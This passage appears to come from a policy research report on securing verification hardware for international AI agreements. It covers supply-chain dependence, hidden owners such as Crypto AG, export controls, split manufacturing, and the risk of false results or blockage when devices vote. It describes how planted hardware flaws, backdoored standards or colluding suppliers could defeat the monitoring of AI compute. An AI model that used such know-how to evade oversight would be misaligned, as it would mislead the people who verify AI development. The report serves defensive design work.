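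The Chinese module makers depend on foreign companies for components. Counterpoint Research points to signal processors from Broadcom and Marvell, and to lasers and optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. But China has the advantage in materials, because the lasers need indium phosphide and China refines about 70% of the world's indium. China has controlled exports of indium phosphide since February 2025, which has tightened supplies for optics makers in the United States and Taiwan, according to Yang in *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain*. Buying from an American supplier may not avoid these controls. AXT has its headquarters in California but makes its indium phosphide wafers in China and needs Beijing's permission to export them.

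The proposed American ban shows that a rule's effect depends heavily on which layer a government regulates. Officials planned to bar all new foreign models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, according to Business Standard's *US drafting ban on Chinese data centre networking devices, says report*. For earlier bans on drones and routers, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defined "foreign-produced" by where a product was made and how much of its content was domestic, according to Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*. Cignal AI points out that firms can easily get round a rule based on country of origin, whereas a rule that names a company applies wherever that company builds. A buyer of taps therefore needs to know where each tap was made and which company made it.

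Quinn thinks fears of spying by transceivers are unfounded, partly because large cloud companies encrypt traffic before it reaches the transceiver. This may not hold for a tap, because Cankaya and colleagues would put theirs where traffic is no longer encrypted, and the prover would have to rely on its own gateway to stop leaks. Quinn thinks sabotage is possible, although there are no publicly confirmed cases of a hidden implant in commercial computing hardware.

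The 3,000 taps would need only about 9,000 transceivers, while the industry shipped more than 42 million faster ones in 2025, so if a maker refused to supply them, the reason would probably be political.

### Three brands with one supplier

In the example, three brands from three blocs could still depend on one manufacturer. TSMC makes AMD's larger FPGAs and has also made chips for Gowin, a Chinese FPGA maker. A European firm that wanted a custom chip might well choose TSMC too. All three units would then depend on Taiwan, and a single intruder in TSMC's systems might be able to attack all of them. Finished products from different countries can also share a chip supplier. Arista of the United States and Napatech of Denmark have both built network-monitoring equipment around AMD's FPGAs.

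Licensed circuit designs are harder to spot. Few chip designers draw every circuit themselves, and many license processor cores from Arm, a British company whose majority owner is Japan's SoftBank. AMD, NanoXplore and Gowin sell FPGAs with Arm cores built in. A tap that only hashes doesn't need a processor core, so each bloc could choose an FPGA without one. The blocs' FPGAs might still share other licensed circuits, such as those that receive high-speed data.

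Products from different countries can also share software. In 2017, researchers led by Matus Nemec of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a software library from Infineon, a German chipmaker, had been generating weak cryptographic keys for at least five years. For some key lengths, an attacker could work out the secret half of a key from the public half. The library ran on Estonia's national identity cards and on security chips in laptops from HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu, which are American, Chinese and Japanese brands. A buyer who chose one of these laptops from each country for independence would have had the same flaw in all three.

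The flaw was apparently an honest mistake, but a government could plant a similar one on purpose. If all three taps used the same flawed library, anyone who knew about the flaw could forge all their signatures, so adding units would not help.

Chip companies often treat the names of their foundries and licensors as confidential, so a buyer can't find these links from a catalogue, and the purchase contract would have to require disclosure. Each supplier could list every licensed circuit, every piece of outside software and the factory that makes each chip. Someone all three blocs accept would then check the lists for names that appear more than once.

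### Crypto AG and the hidden owner

A supplier can also lie about who owns it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries over several decades, and Switzerland's neutrality was part of the appeal. In February 2020, Greg Miller of The Washington Post, working with the German broadcaster ZDF, revealed that the company had belonged to American and West German intelligence. The main evidence was the CIA's classified history of the operation.

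The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought Crypto AG in 1970. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped hide their ownership. The American codebreaking agency, the NSA, had already designed the inner workings of one of the company's encryption machines in the 1960s, and it continued to influence later models. The company sold secure machines to some friendly governments and weakened ones to others, including Iran, India and Pakistan. Most of its employees did not know about the agencies' involvement. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

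Crypto AG would have looked excellent on a supply map because its engineers, factory and address were all Swiss. Only the owner's name would have been missing, and a careful buyer should treat an owner who can't be identified as hostile. A buyer could not have relied on the Swiss government's assurance either. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that the country's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company.

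Because customers received different versions, a friendly government could have tested its own machine thoroughly, found nothing wrong and recommended the company to others. Buyers of taps should therefore insist that everyone gets the same design, and compare units delivered to different customers.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, so the most powerful rivals may have been suspicious all along. Taps are also easier to check than cipher machines. Crypto AG's customers could not easily tell a weak cipher from a strong one by its output, but a prover with a copy of the traffic can recompute every hash. A hidden owner would do better to weaken the tap's signing keys, which nobody else can recompute. The search for hidden owners should therefore be most thorough for the key-storage chip and its firmware.

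### How American rules reach foreign factories

Even an honest supplier with a known owner may have to obey a foreign government. American export rules apply to American products anywhere in the world. They also apply to many foreign products if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the product's value, usually 25%, or 10% for a few embargoed countries.

The foreign direct product rule goes further and can cover a foreign-made item with no American parts, if the maker used certain American technology or software, or used a factory that relies on certain American machines. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the rule a "sweeping regulation". Chip factories find it hard to avoid in practice because three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make many of the machines that a modern factory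 needs.

In 2020, the US Commerce Department used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, was making Huawei's chips in Taiwan. It stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and stopped deliveries in September, although Huawei had been one of its largest customers. If the US government wrote a similar rule for taps, TSMC would probably obey it too.

The US government can also restrict access to chip design software. In May 2025, it told the three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to stop selling to China without a licence. It lifted the restriction about five weeks later. Siemens is a German company, but its chip software business is based in Oregon, so a European bloc would not avoid American control by choosing Siemens.

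Several governments can have power over one factory. TSMC's plant in Nanjing makes 28-nanometre chips. Taiwan has jurisdiction over the owner, and China has jurisdiction over the site. Since the end of 2025, TSMC has also needed an annual licence from the US government to bring in American machines and spare parts.

Export rules don't cover every chip or customer, and a designer can sometimes stay below their thresholds. The United States and its partners control exports of FPGAs whose combined high-speed links can send 500 gigabits a second or more. The mid-range FPGA in Cankaya and colleagues' example is well above that limit. The example tap takes in only 200 gigabits a second, so a smaller FPGA could handle that and would be easier to export. However, the US government can change the threshold or blacklist a particular buyer.

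Import rules can also be an obstacle, since American data centres in the example would have to accept Chinese taps. Quinn reports that since October 13, 2026, the FCC has barred approval of devices that contain logic chips or transceivers from companies on its blacklist. The largest Chinese transceiver makers were not on the blacklist as of September. An agreement would probably need an explicit exemption for verification hardware.

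China has started writing similar rules. In October 2025, it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the rule the next month as part of a trade truce. Broad rules can also weaken the government that makes them. CNAS warns that American controls give foreign firms a reason to remove American suppliers, which would gradually reduce Washington's leverage.

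### Counting the governments that could stop production

Once the map is complete, the buyer can work out the smallest number of governments that could together stop production of each part everywhere. For every way of making an acceptable version of the part, the buyer lists the governments that could block it on their own. The buyer then finds the smallest group that includes at least one government from every list.

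For the tap's main chip, suppose there are three options, and count only governments that could stop production within months:

- AMD supplies an FPGA made by TSMC, which either the United States or Taiwan could stop.
- STMicroelectronics makes a European custom chip in France, which France could stop.
- SMIC makes a Chinese FPGA in China, which China could stop.

No government appears twice, so it would take three governments to stop all production. If the Chinese FPGA came from TSMC instead, Taiwan and France could stop it together. If the Europeans also moved their chip to TSMC, Taiwan could stop it alone, although the customer would still see the same three brands.

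The table also gives rough counts for the other parts, based on the suppliers above and on the assumption that each bloc uses factories in its own region where it can. The longer-term count includes machines, spare parts and design software.

| Part | Within months | Over several years | Reason for the longer-term count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chip, 28 nanometres | 3 | 1 | American machines and design software |
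| Key-storage chip | 3 | 1 | American machines and design software |
| Flash memory | 3 | 1 | American machines |
| 100-gigabit transceiver | 3 | 1 or 2 | American machines for its chips, Chinese indium for its lasers |
| Signal processor for faster links | 1 | 1 | The leading suppliers are American |
| Circuit board | 3 or more | 3 or more | Many countries have makers |
| FPGA configuration | 3 | 3 | Each bloc can write its own and keep its tools |

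A device is no harder to stop than its most vulnerable part, so the example tap scores 3 in the short term and 1 in the long term. Adding a fast signal processor would lower the short-term score to 1.

The long-term score may be too pessimistic. The United States put SMIC on its export blacklist in December 2020 and has tightened controls on Chinese chipmaking several times since. SMIC's revenue still more than doubled by 2024, mostly from mature chips. American pressure has held back China's most advanced chips much more than its older ones. A tap that needs only mature processes is therefore less exposed to American export law than the map indicates.

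The test also assumes that any bloc's chip is an acceptable replacement for another's. But in the example, every link needs one unit from each bloc, so China or either of the other two blocs could leave all 1,000 links incomplete by refusing to ship its own taps.

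## Choosing how to divide production between countries

Dividing the work differently could remove China's power to leave the links in the tap example incomplete, but it would create other weaknesses. The blocs could make equipment for each other, build one device together, buy from a country outside the dispute, or split production of a single chip between two factories. In each case they have to decide who designs, makes and installs the device, and those choices determine what each side must believe to rely on the result.

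*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the study that proposed the guarantee processor, is the most useful guide. It discusses combining overlapping parts from rival blocs, having each bloc make equipment for the other, and producing joint designs in a factory under oversight. These are all proposals, but the evidence on split manufacture is firmer because researchers have used it to make test chips.

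### Parallel devices from each bloc

Aarne and Petrie suggest overlapping parts for countries that struggle to work together. Each bloc would design and make its own security processor to a common specification, and everything would pass through both. In one version, the device locks unless the two outputs match. The United States would then need to trust only the American processor, because a false report from the Chinese one would not match it, and China would likewise need to trust only its own. Countries in neither bloc could also rely on the pair if they believed the two blocs would not collude. The idea works best with very few blocs, ideally two.

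However, both sides must trust whatever compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie leave the technical details for later work, and some look awkward. Two uncompromised processors would still produce different outputs if each signed with its own secret key or generated its own random numbers. The comparison would therefore have to happen before signing, and the blocs would have to generate any random numbers jointly.

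The comparing circuit needs a casing that both sides trust, because an attacker who reached the circuit could bypass both processors. Aarne and Petrie propose nesting several enclosures, each designed and made by a different bloc. A Chinese attacker who knew a secret way through the Chinese layer would still have to defeat the American one. But a second layer would make both cooling and repairs harder. AI chips give off a great deal of heat, and Petrie and Aarne (2025) say in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the companion volume on engineering, that makers would have to adapt existing tamper-proof casings to cope with it. If the casings disable the chip when they sense tampering, a false alarm in either layer would be enough to lose the chip.

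A corrupt processor could also sabotage the prover. If any mismatch locks the device, China could program its processor to cause one at a chosen moment and shut down American data centres. Petrie and Aarne suggest three processors with a majority vote as one option, but warn that adding processors from different makers may increase the risk of sabotage by a single compromised one.

Parallel taps avoid most of these problems. They only read copies of the traffic, so none can block it. They also need no shared circuit to compare hashes, because each government can do that itself. Technicians from each bloc could install their own units while the others watched. The prover must still accept three devices in its gateway with access to its traffic.

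How much power China would gain by withholding taps depends largely on what the agreement requires. China's taps in American data centres are there to reassure China, so if a link may keep running without one, China would mainly be giving up its own evidence. But China could halt American work by refusing to supply its taps if the agreement requires all three on every link.

### Reciprocal production of enclosures

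Under reciprocal production, each bloc makes the enclosures that guard the other's AI chips. The United States would design and build the enclosures for Chinese data centres, and China would build those for American ones. Each maker has a strong reason to do the job well, because its enclosures must keep out the other side's engineers.

The verifier therefore needs to trust only its own casing. It would also want its own technicians to seal the chips inside, or at least to watch, since the casing is useless if someone has already altered the chip. The prover has to believe that the casing can't be used for spying. Aarne and Petrie think the prover could ease many such fears by denying the casing's maker the access needed to exploit a back door.

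They consider this promising for enclosures but probably not feasible for guarantee processors. A guarantee processor may enforce an operating licence, which is permission to run that expires unless renewed. If the United States made the processors for Chinese data centres, it could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use it to restrict Chinese chips in ways China never agreed to. Keeping Americans out of the building would not prevent this, because the processor handles everything that goes into or out of the AI chip, and an ordinary-looking message could trigger the flaw.

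Some casings raise the same worry. A casing that destroys the chip when someone opens it needs a sensor, a power source and a trigger. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely, but a malicious maker could still hide a timer in it that needs no signal. Reciprocal production is therefore safest for casings that reveal tampering without responding to it. Petrie and Aarne expect these to be quicker and simpler to develop, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism, but they work only where inspectors can examine them.

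At the high-security end of the market, only four devices had the top rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for security hardware, in April 2025. IBM and Private Machines sold all four. Petrie and Aarne found no public record of anyone breaking them but could not tell how well they would withstand an attack by a government.

Cankaya's design, in which the United States trusts the hashing chip on a Chinese link, amounts to reciprocal chip production. This is much safer than a reciprocal guarantee processor because the hashing chip is a tap and cannot stop a Chinese computer. A good test for reciprocal production is whether the part could interrupt the prover's work.

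### One joint design from one watched factory

The blocs could instead agree on a single device and watch the factory that makes it. The quickest way to design one is to adapt an existing security chip, and Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard of this kind. They doubt it would be good enough for long. Commercial designers usually plan for attackers who are weaker than governments, and they hurry to release their products. Most buyers can't judge the security of what they buy. The security features may also depend so heavily on the maker's other technology that another manufacturer could not copy them without copying that technology too.

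The alternative is a new design by engineers from the rival countries, who would have to justify each choice to one another. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers, and cryptographers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept secret information that would let them predict its output. DES contains tables of numbers that the NSA helped to shape, and nobody explained their purpose at the time. The tables later turned out to protect against an attack that was not yet public when DES was designed. Outsiders had reason to suspect both standards, and could have told the two cases apart only if the design choices had been explained.

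Joint work matters most for the enclosure. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program or a chip's logic meets its specification, but such proofs are much harder for physical defences. Existing enclosures may also be too weak for an agreement between governments.

Representatives of each major bloc would watch production in the factory, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips. A jointly supervised team could then install them. Each bloc would have to trust its reviewers to notice a subtle flaw in the design and its inspectors to notice a switched chip. If either group failed, every device could be compromised at once. The host government could also expel the inspectors, close the factory or keep its output. A second factory in another bloc would help with supply, but it would reproduce any flaw in the shared design.

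### Open designs and what a factory makes

Joint designers could start from existing work. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip that protects keys and checks the software a computer starts with. Caliptra is an open-source block with a similar job, which chipmakers build into larger data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie name both as promising examples, along with seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. They suggest using such work directly and note that governments or philanthropists could easily give the projects more resources.

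Reviewers in every bloc can read an open design, and each bloc could manufacture it in its own factory. But Google led the launch of OpenTitan, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, so China might not accept either design without a long review because of their origin. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a sufficiently suspicious government may insist on a new design.

A public design also doesn't prove what a factory made. Engineers describe the chip's behaviour in code. Software converts the code into a list of logic gates and their connections, then converts that list into a layout, the pattern of shapes that the factory prints. *Trustless Supply Chains*, an essay from the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots, explains that the code may be public while the layout stays secret. A layout reveals details of the factory's process that factories forbid customers to publish.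 OpenTitan's developers have released much of their design but not the layout. Withholding the layout lets them use better manufacturing processes.

A fully open chip would have to use an old manufacturing process. The most advanced process Flashbots found with public design rules was SkyWater's 130-nanometre process in the United States. Making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much, with power use or speed five to ten times worse. That might be acceptable for a chip that only signs a hash each second, but it would be a serious drawback for one that hashes 100 gigabits a second.

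Flashbots describes a compromise in which the factory shows the secret layout to a committee. The members check that the layout follows from the public design and that images of a finished chip match the layout. One honest member is enough to expose a mismatch. Outsiders have less reason to trust members picked by the factory, but an agreement could let each bloc appoint its own. The factory might still refuse, since images of its chips could reveal the same secrets as the layout.

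Even a published layout would only show what the factory was supposed to print. Someone would have to compare it with finished chips, and the most reliable ways of doing so destroy the chips. A perfect match would still not prove that a chip is secure, because the factory might have kept a copy of its secret key. Flashbots prefers chips that generate their own keys from electrical noise, ideally after they reach the buyer.

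Open designs mainly help reviewers find mistakes and back doors in the design itself. They also make parallel production easier, since three blocs could build the same logic in three factories. But all three chips would share any flaw the reviewers missed.

### Production in a third country

The rivals could also buy the devices from a supplier in a country that both consider neutral. The supplier's engineers might use their own design or one that the rivals had approved, and its technicians could install the devices on both sides. Each rival would have to believe that the country could resist pressure from the other and that the supplier's stated owner really owned it.

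The evidence for this arrangement is thin. The closest proposal is for a data centre, not a factory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that governments might build a facility in a neutral country to repeat declared AI jobs. They don't think the location alone would make it trustworthy, because any of the firms that supplied its chips, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or Intel, might have introduced a vulnerability.

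A neutral factory could also fall under American export rules, as TSMC did, or have a hidden owner, as Crypto AG did. A third country is therefore safer as an additional source than as the only one. If each rival also has its own tap on a link, a neutral tap can help settle a disagreement without either rival having to trust it completely.

### Split manufacture

Split manufacture divides the making of a single chip between two foundries. Chips are built from the bottom up, starting with the transistors and the finest wires and finishing with the thicker wires that connect distant parts. The buyer can have an advanced but untrusted foundry make the lower layers, then send the unfinished chips to a trusted foundry, possibly an older one, for the upper wiring. According to *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019), the advanced foundry sees only a "sea of largely unconnected gates",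 so it should struggle to copy the chip or find the right place for a hardware Trojan.

*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces split manufacturing to a paper that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford sent to DARPA, the American military research agency, in about 2006. Experiments have shown that the manufacturing works. In one, GlobalFoundries made the transistors in Singapore and IBM added the wiring in Burlington, on a 130-nanometre process. The memory chips ran as fast as ones made entirely in Singapore. Across several demonstrations, almost no chips were faulty and performance fell by about 5%.

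It is much less clear how well the missing wires stay secret. Design software places connected parts close together to save space and time, so an attacker can guess the missing wires by joining each loose end to the nearest plausible partner. The first attack of this kind, in 2013, recovered an average of 96% of the hidden connections, but the largest circuit tested had only about 3,500 gates. A later group attacked a circuit of 847,000 gates and recovered at most 5.5% of the connections, although its best shortlist included the correct partner 82% of the time.

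Another group ignored distance and used a logic solver to search for wiring that reproduced the chip's behaviour. The search succeeded completely on a circuit of about 94,000 gates. Perez and Pagliarini conclude that the method's security is still debated, partly because researchers test it on different circuits and measure success differently.

Verification chips look like poor candidates for split production because they are small, which leaves an attacker fewer connections to guess. Hashing also repeats the same operations many times, and Perez and Pagliarini note that an attacker who recovers one copy of a repeated block might be able to recover the others. They give cryptographic circuits as an example.

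Split manufacture doesn't protect a chip if the untrusted foundry already has the full list of gates and connections. It therefore fits badly with open designs, because publishing a design for rivals to review would give the foundry that list or most of what it needs to reconstruct it. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) offers a version with mathematical proofs of security, in which the chip stays locked until the wiring stage supplies a secret key. But the proofs assume the usual case, in which the foundry has only the lower layers. The rivals would also have to agree on who holds the key.

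Two governments that distrust each other would face a more basic problem, because the method assumes that the buyer trusts the foundry that adds the wiring and usually the plants that assemble and test the chip. If a Chinese foundry made the transistors and an American one added the wiring, the United States might be satisfied, but China would have to trust the American work. With the roles reversed, the United States would have to trust the Chinese foundry's wiring. One design in the survey tolerates two untrusted foundries, but it needs an unusual kind of transistor.

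Split manufacture also makes supply more fragile, since either country can stop production. The two foundries' processes must be compatible, and designers may have to rework standard circuit blocks that are split between the foundries. In 2020 Perez and Pagliarini found no industry-supported way to divide production like this, and few of the researchers whose work they reviewed had tested their ideas on real chips.

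An FPGA's circuit is easier to hide from the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne also suggest varying the configuration while keeping the logic the same, so that someone who planted a Trojan in advance could not predict what each part of the chip would do. This helps even if the logic is public.

A newer form of split manufacture uses chiplets, small chips that manufacturers mount side by side on a silicon base called an interposer. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) propose buying the chiplets from untrusted makers and having a trusted domestic factory make the interposer on a mature process, such as 65 or 90 nanometres. All messages between chiplets must cross the interposer, where monitoring circuits block any request for memory that the sender isn't allowed to use. The interposer also contains the network connections, so one chiplet can't impersonate another, as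 *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) also argues. On a 64-core design, the monitoring slowed benchmark programs by about 4% on average.

This could suit a guarantee processor mounted beside an AI chip. But the monitors control only which data a chiplet can reach, so a chiplet allowed to read some data could still calculate a false hash from it. The rivals would also have to agree on who makes the interposer.

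### Whether concentration would be better

Some researchers want chip production to be more concentrated. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments start early on centralizing and tracking AI chips and their supply chain. Many kinds of verification fail if a country can make AI chips in secret, and an agreement needs fewer members if fewer countries have large amounts of computing power. They also want each country to gather its AI chips in fewer data centres, so that inspectors have fewer sites to monitor and secure. When they wrote, the newest AI chips came from fewer than 20 factories.

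*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, because only a handful of companies provide the advanced chips, packaging, fast memory and chip-printing machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

Concentrating AI chip production has the benefit of giving someone the power to halt it, but for taps that power is the main danger, so verification devices need almost the opposite approach. The two policies can still coexist because they mostly involve different factories. A 28-nanometre foundry that makes hashing chips could not switch to making competitive AI chips. Verification also needs far fewer devices, with 3,000 taps in the example against an estimate, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

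The argument for fewer sites is strong for a joint device, because every bloc must watch every factory that makes it, and one site is far easier to manage than three. With parallel or reciprocal devices, each bloc can watch its own factory and has much less need to inspect its rival's, so adding factories doesn't necessarily add inspections and the argument for fewer sites is weak.

Guarantee processors present a real conflict, since governments would need them in much larger numbers. Petrie and colleagues would let several AI chips share one processor, but even with eight chips per processor, the 20.2 million chips would need about 2.5 million processors.

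Petrie and Aarne think building the guarantee processor into the AI chip itself would give the best security, because signals that stay inside a chip are hard to intercept or change. But the processor would then come from the same few advanced factories as the AI chip. A separate processor is easier to detach, but it can come from a different maker and, if it is simple enough, from an older factory. Governments that care most about not depending on one another's factories should prefer a separate processor.

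Export controls could also make the two policies conflict. Scher and Thiergart favour controls on chipmaking equipment because they would limit the number of countries that inspectors have to cover. If those controls extended to older machines, they could keep other blocs from equipping the factories they need to make taps. An agreement that aimed to concentrate AI chip production and disperse verification hardware production would need to exempt equipment for mature processes, or at least the factories that make the verification hardware.

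### Combining the arrangements

Aarne and Petrie expect different approaches to suit different components, so the blocs don't have to choose one arrangement for a whole device. Existing designs may be good enough for firmware and chip logic, because reviewers can check these after they are written. Physical defences probably need close collaboration from the start. Aarne and Petrie keep the guarantee processor and its enclosure separate partly so that different parties can make them.

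For the example taps, the best combination is probably a hashing chip and transceivers from each bloc's own suppliers, with splitters from any maker whose samples pass inspection. The blocs could agree on a public specification for the firmware and each write their own version, so that one mistake is less likely to affect all three. The choice is harder for a guarantee processor, because a corrupt one can stop the prover's work. A joint design is the better long-term choice for that processor, despite the risk of a shared flaw.

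The table applies this reasoning to each kind of part. Aarne and Petrie give no advice on optical parts, so the judgements on those are based on how easily both sides can inspect them.

| Arrangement | Chips | Enclosures | Optical parts | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel devices | Best for taps; risky for guarantee processors, since one corrupt chip can halt work | Good as nested layers, if cooling and repairs allow | Good for transceivers; unnecessary for splitters | Good, if each bloc writes its own version |
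| Reciprocal production | Good for taps that only read a copy; poor for guarantee processors | Good for casings that reveal tampering; risky for those that can destroy chips | Good for a tap's transceivers; unnecessary for splitters | Poor where it could stop the prover's chips |
| Joint design, one watched factory | Best for guarantee processors, but one flaw affects every unit | Best for casings that can destroy chips | Unnecessary for splitters; possible for transceivers | Good, because every bloc can review the code |
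| Third country | Useful as an extra source | Useful as an extra source | Good for splitters, if both sides inspect samples | Little benefit |
| Split manufacture | Poor for small chips and public designs | Does not apply | Does not apply to splitters; little benefit for transceivers | Does not apply |

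## Deciding how many independent sources are needed

When each bloc puts its own tap on a link or its own cluster in the auditing room, the governments have to agree on what to do if the devices produce different results. That rule largely determines whether adding a third device makes false results much rarer or makes the whole system easier to block.

### Matching and voting

Suppose three clusters, each from a different source, check whether a job in a data centre broke an agreement. Each has an independent probability *p* = 0.1 of being corrupt, and corrupt clusters work together. Relying on a single cluster would carry a 10% risk of a false result and the same risk that someone blocks the check.

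Under a matching rule, a result counts only if all three clusters agree. A false result then requires all three to be corrupt, which has probability *p*³ = 0.001. But one corrupt cluster can block every result by disagreeing, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.271. Compared with using a single cluster, matching makes a false result 100 times less likely and a blockage almost three times as likely.

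Under a voting rule, two of the three clusters are enough to decide a result. A false result takes at least two corrupt clusters, which has a probability of 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.028. Blocking a result has the same probability, because two honest clusters can outvote a single corrupt one.

More generally, if *k* of *n* clusters must agree, it takes *k* corrupt clusters to produce a false result and *n* − *k* + 1 to block a result. For a fixed number of sources, raising *k* makes a false result less likely but a blockage more likely. Adding sources can reduce both risks. If three of five clusters must agree, each risk falls to about 0.009.

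### Leaks and controlled outputs

Neither rule prevents leaks if every cluster can read the prover's secrets and has some way to transmit them. One corrupt cluster is then enough to leak them, so the risk of a leak is 0.271 with three sources and 0.41 with five.

Controlled outputs lower the leak risk. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the prover rechecks everything the tap sends out, so a corrupt tap could leak data only if the containment also had a gap, such as a radio signal that the sensors miss. If there is a 5% chance of a gap that any tap could use, the leak risk for three taps falls from 27% to about 1.4%. A fourth tap would raise it only to 1.7%.

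In the auditing room, comparing the three clusters' results determines what is released. To hide a secret in a released result, an attacker would have to corrupt all three clusters if their results must match (a 0.1% chance), but only two if the majority decides (a 2.8% chance). Requiring a match also lets the prover's own cluster block any message that contains more than it should.

### Common-cause failure

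These figures assume that the sources fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one problem defeats several devices at once. The problem might be a hidden shared supplier, a mistake in the common specification or a spy with access to more than one factory.

Suppose a tenth of each cluster's 10% risk of corruption is shared. Each cluster then has a 1% risk from something that corrupts all of them together and a separate 9% risk of its own. The chance that all three are corrupt is about 0.01 + 0.09³, or 0.011, which is 11 times the 0.001 chance if their risks were fully independent.

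| Rule | False result, independent sources | False result, a tenth of the risk shared | Blockage, independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All of three must agree | 0.1% | 1.1% | 27% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| All of five must agree | 0.001% | 1.0% | 41% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Adding sources cannot bring the risk of a false result below the shared 1%. Under matching, going from three sources to five barely reduces that risk and makes a blockage much more likely. The blocs would do better to spend the money on finding and removing shared causes.

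### Experiments on separately written programs

Programmers who work separately often make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program in Pascal from the same specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students did not discuss the work with one another. Once each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs.

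The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

All the participants in the experiment worked from the same specification, which may have caused some of the shared mistakes. Using students probably raised the error rate, since Shape of Code notes that later studies found far fewer errors. The experiment also covered only honest mistakes in software, so it can't show how often chips from different factories share a flaw or how often governments conspire.

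A bloc that writes firmware today would probably use AI. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. The agents attempted 69 programs, and 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs wrongly calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

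Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting is good at removing that kind of outlier. It helps much less when two programs in a group share a mistake. The worst groups failed 419 times, about as often as a typical flawed program did alone.

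Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five gave 44%. When the same model wrote every program in a group, these figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language or the instructions made much less difference than changing the model. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, so newer ones may give different percentages.

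Separate firmware from each bloc is therefore worth having, but the blocs can't multiply the failure rates to estimate how often all the versions would fail together. They should also test the common specification, especially for unusual inputs, because Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped most on these. For example, if the specification didn't cover damaged packets, all three teams might leave them out of the hash, and the prover could then hide data in packets it damaged on purpose.

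Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail. If each of two programs fails on one input in 10,000, independence predicts a joint failure once in 100 million inputs. Confirming with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher would take about 300 million tests with no joint failures.

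A tap has the advantage of running many tests quickly. In the example with 3,000 taps, each produces 625,000 hashes a second in each direction, so 300 million tests would take about eight minutes. These tests can catch accidental errors that show up in ordinary traffic, but they would probably not reveal a planted flaw triggered only by one particular message.

### Why such sums mislead about governments

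A government that has tampered with a device can choose when to cheat, whereas a faulty program fails whenever it receives an input that triggers the fault. The government could let the device work correctly through 10,000 routine audits and then falsify the one that matters, so a good record is weak evidence that the device has not been tampered with.

Governments also disagree about which sources are likely to be corrupt, and those sources may collude. Suppose the three clusters come from the United States, a close American ally and China. China might estimate a 90% chance that Washington can control the American cluster, 50% for the ally's and 1% for its own. Even if these chances are independent, China would see a 46% risk that Washington could produce a false result under the voting rule. Under matching, the risk would be 0.45%.

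Now suppose the two allies do collude. The effect depends on the rule and on whose data centre they are auditing.

| Data centre | Two of three must agree | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | The allies can invent a violation and outvote China | China can block a false accusation, but also a true one |
| American | The allies can approve a forbidden job and outvote China | China can block a false approval, but also a true one |

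Voting would leave China no better protected than if it had no cluster. China would know from its own cluster that the official result was false, but could not stop it. If the results had to match, the same conspiracy would cause a deadlock, which China could at least see and contest.

Replacing the ally with a neutral country only partly solves the problem. Under voting, the neutral cluster's vote decides every dispute between the two rivals, so each rival has a strong reason to corrupt the neutral cluster's supplier.

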